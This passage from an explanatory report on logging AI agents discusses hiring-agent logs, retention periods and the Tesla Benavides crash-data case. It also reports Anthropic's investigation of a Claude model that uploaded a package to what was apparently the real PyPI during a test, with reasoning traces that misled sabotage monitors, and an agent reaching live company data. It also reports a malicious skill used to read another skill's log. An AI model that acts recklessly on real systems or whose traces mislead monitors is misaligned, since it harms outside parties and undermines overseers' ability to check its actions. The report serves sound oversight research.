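- They showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. The original trace had clearly done so for only about 1% of actions.
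- Just before the model committed itself to the upload, they added evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged in 88% of reruns that its target might be real, compared with about 11% without the evidence. But it went ahead about 45% of the time in both cases.
- When they inserted a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route. In 22% of these reruns it looked for a simulated way to do it instead.

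If the model had gone ahead only because it thought the internet was simulated, the added evidence should have made it stop more often. Its stated reason was therefore an incomplete explanation at best, although the last result suggests that it was relevant. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness, and admits that it should not have relied on the model's own words to make such strong claims about what the model believed. It found no evidence that the model was knowingly dishonest.

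The trace from another incident was more reliable. In it, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When investigators added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, as one would expect if the stated assumption had affected its decision.

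A misleading trace can also fool the software meant to catch such behaviour. Anthropic tested new monitors that read reasoning traces for signs of sabotage and recklessness. The monitors caught the other incidents but would have missed the PyPI attack, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. An auditor should therefore check a trace against the actions and results.

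The evidence has weaknesses because Anthropic was investigating its own models and relied heavily on other AI models to classify the results. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to conduct its own investigation with access to the transcripts.

Bindschaedler and colleagues left reasoning traces out of Agent Flight Recorder. They argue that traces vary between models and versions, that they raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers to log them. Some providers also show customers only a summary of the trace. An employer that buys access to such a model may then be able to store only the summary, while the provider keeps the full text on its servers briefly after the agent finishes, or not at all. If an applicant sued, neither side could run the kind of test Anthropic ran, which requires the full transcript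 and access to the same version of the model.

This would matter less in the forklift case, because the log already shows that the agent read only the first page. A trace would be more useful if the agent had read both pages and rejected her anyway. It might include a gap in her employment that the email left out, but if the gap were missing from the trace too, that would not prove it had played no part.

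### A crash record that Tesla could not find

*Benavides v. Tesla*, an American lawsuit over a fatal crash, shows what can happen when only one side can search for a machine's records. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a parked car and two people beside it in Key Largo, Florida, after the driver looked away to pick up his phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

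According to Electrek (2025), the car packed its video and sensor data into a file and sent it to Tesla within about three minutes. After Tesla's server confirmed receipt, the car marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. For years afterwards, Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have this data.

The lawyers eventually obtained the car's computer from the police. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker working for the lawyers examined a copy of its contents in October 2024 and found key data within minutes, along with the server's confirmation. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

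Tesla called this a mistake and denied hiding anything (Fortune, 2025). The judge did not find enough evidence that the failure was intentional, but ordered Tesla to pay what the lawyers had spent on recovering the data. In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33% responsible for the fatal Autopilot crash, and Tesla faces damages of $243 million. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Jenkins, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, lists it as pending.

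Both sides said the record helped them. Tesla argued that the video proved an attentive driver would have had time to brake, and the victims' lawyers argued that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn the driver. The jury could judge these arguments better with the data than without it.

An order by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) describes how Tesla can search for such a file by the number of the car's Autopilot computer or the number of the trip. Outsiders could not repeat that search, so they could not tell whether a missing file had been deleted, or whether Tesla had failed to find it or did not want to produce it. The confirmation on the car's computer proved that Tesla had received the file, regardless of what the company's own search found.

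Someone rejected by an AI agent usually has no computer to recover for evidence, as there might be after a crash. A receipt from the employer for her log record could serve the same purpose as the server's confirmation.

### What a full log collects about other people

A full log contains everything the agent read. For the hiring agent, that includes every CV and perhaps references, medical explanations for career gaps and whatever else a search turned up. The log may also contain passwords and access tokens from the agent's tool calls. Surapani and colleagues warn that this makes a complete log a valuable target.

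The agent's own features can expose the log too. Pirch and colleagues wrote a malicious skill, an add-on that gives an agent new abilities, and used it to read another skill's private log. The attack worked on all three agents where the test applied.

The employer can avoid much of this by not copying documents into the log. If the recruitment file already contains the CV, the log needs only the CV's hash and a record of which pages the agent read. The employer then has one copy to find, instead of several, when it deletes the CV. A web page may change the next day, so the employer would need to keep a copy for as long as it wants to be able to check what the agent saw.

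Surapani and colleagues also suggest recording the full history for high-risk actions and only a summary for the rest. In the example, sending a rejection should have a fuller record than opening a calendar. The employer should set these categories in advance, because an agent that chose which of its actions were important could leave out the ones that mattered.

### Different periods for different parts

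The eight fields, the documents and the hashes do not all have to last equally long. A reasonable scheme for the hiring agent might be:

| Part of the log | Contents | Retention period | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full content | Prompts, tool results, copies of web pages, reasoning traces | 30 days | Testing why the agent acted as it did |
| Action records | The eight fields, with codes for names and hashes for documents | One year | Establishing what the agent did, in what order and on whose authority |
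| Hashes and totals | Published batch values, and rejections by group and model version | Several years | Checking that surviving records are genuine, and comparing rejection rates over time |

If an employer receives 1,000 applications a month, keeping full content for 30 days instead of a year would mean storing it for roughly 1,000 people at a time instead of 12,000. These retention periods are a judgement, and local law may override them. For example, California's four-year rule for hiring systems leaves little data that can be deleted after 30 days.

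Thirty days is a short time for an applicant who has just been rejected for a job. The rejection email could tell her how to ask the employer to keep the full record, but many people won't reply. If she complains after four months, the employer will still have the action record, and federal rules will have required it to keep her application too. Together these would prove that the agent never opened the second page. The reasoning trace would be gone, and that would hurt her most if she suspected that the stated reason was not the real one.

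Some events should automatically extend the retention period. In the example, software could easily detect that the email went out before the approval and preserve everything about that batch. The employer could also keep a small random sample of complete records, perhaps 50 a month, for a year and let only the people who review them have access. This would help it find mistakes that nobody complains about.

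The long-lived records still need care. Rejection totals for a small group may identify someone. Agent Flight Recorder leaves each tool's name and the time readable after the content becomes unreadable. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying the keys would always satisfy the GDPR.

This scheme would probably have been enough to discover Anthropic's January incident. The first scan of the 481 million transcripts looked for things like public internet addresses, which would often appear in the parameters of a tool call and so in the one-year records. But with only those records, Anthropic could not have rerun the model from the middle of an attack, and might still believe its July explanation. A company that tests dangerous abilities therefore has good reason to keep full transcripts for much longer than an employer does. Tests against fictional companies also contain little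 personal data, unless the agent reaches a real system. In one of the incidents, Claude reached several hundred rows of live data in a real company's database, and a complete transcript may well contain some of them.
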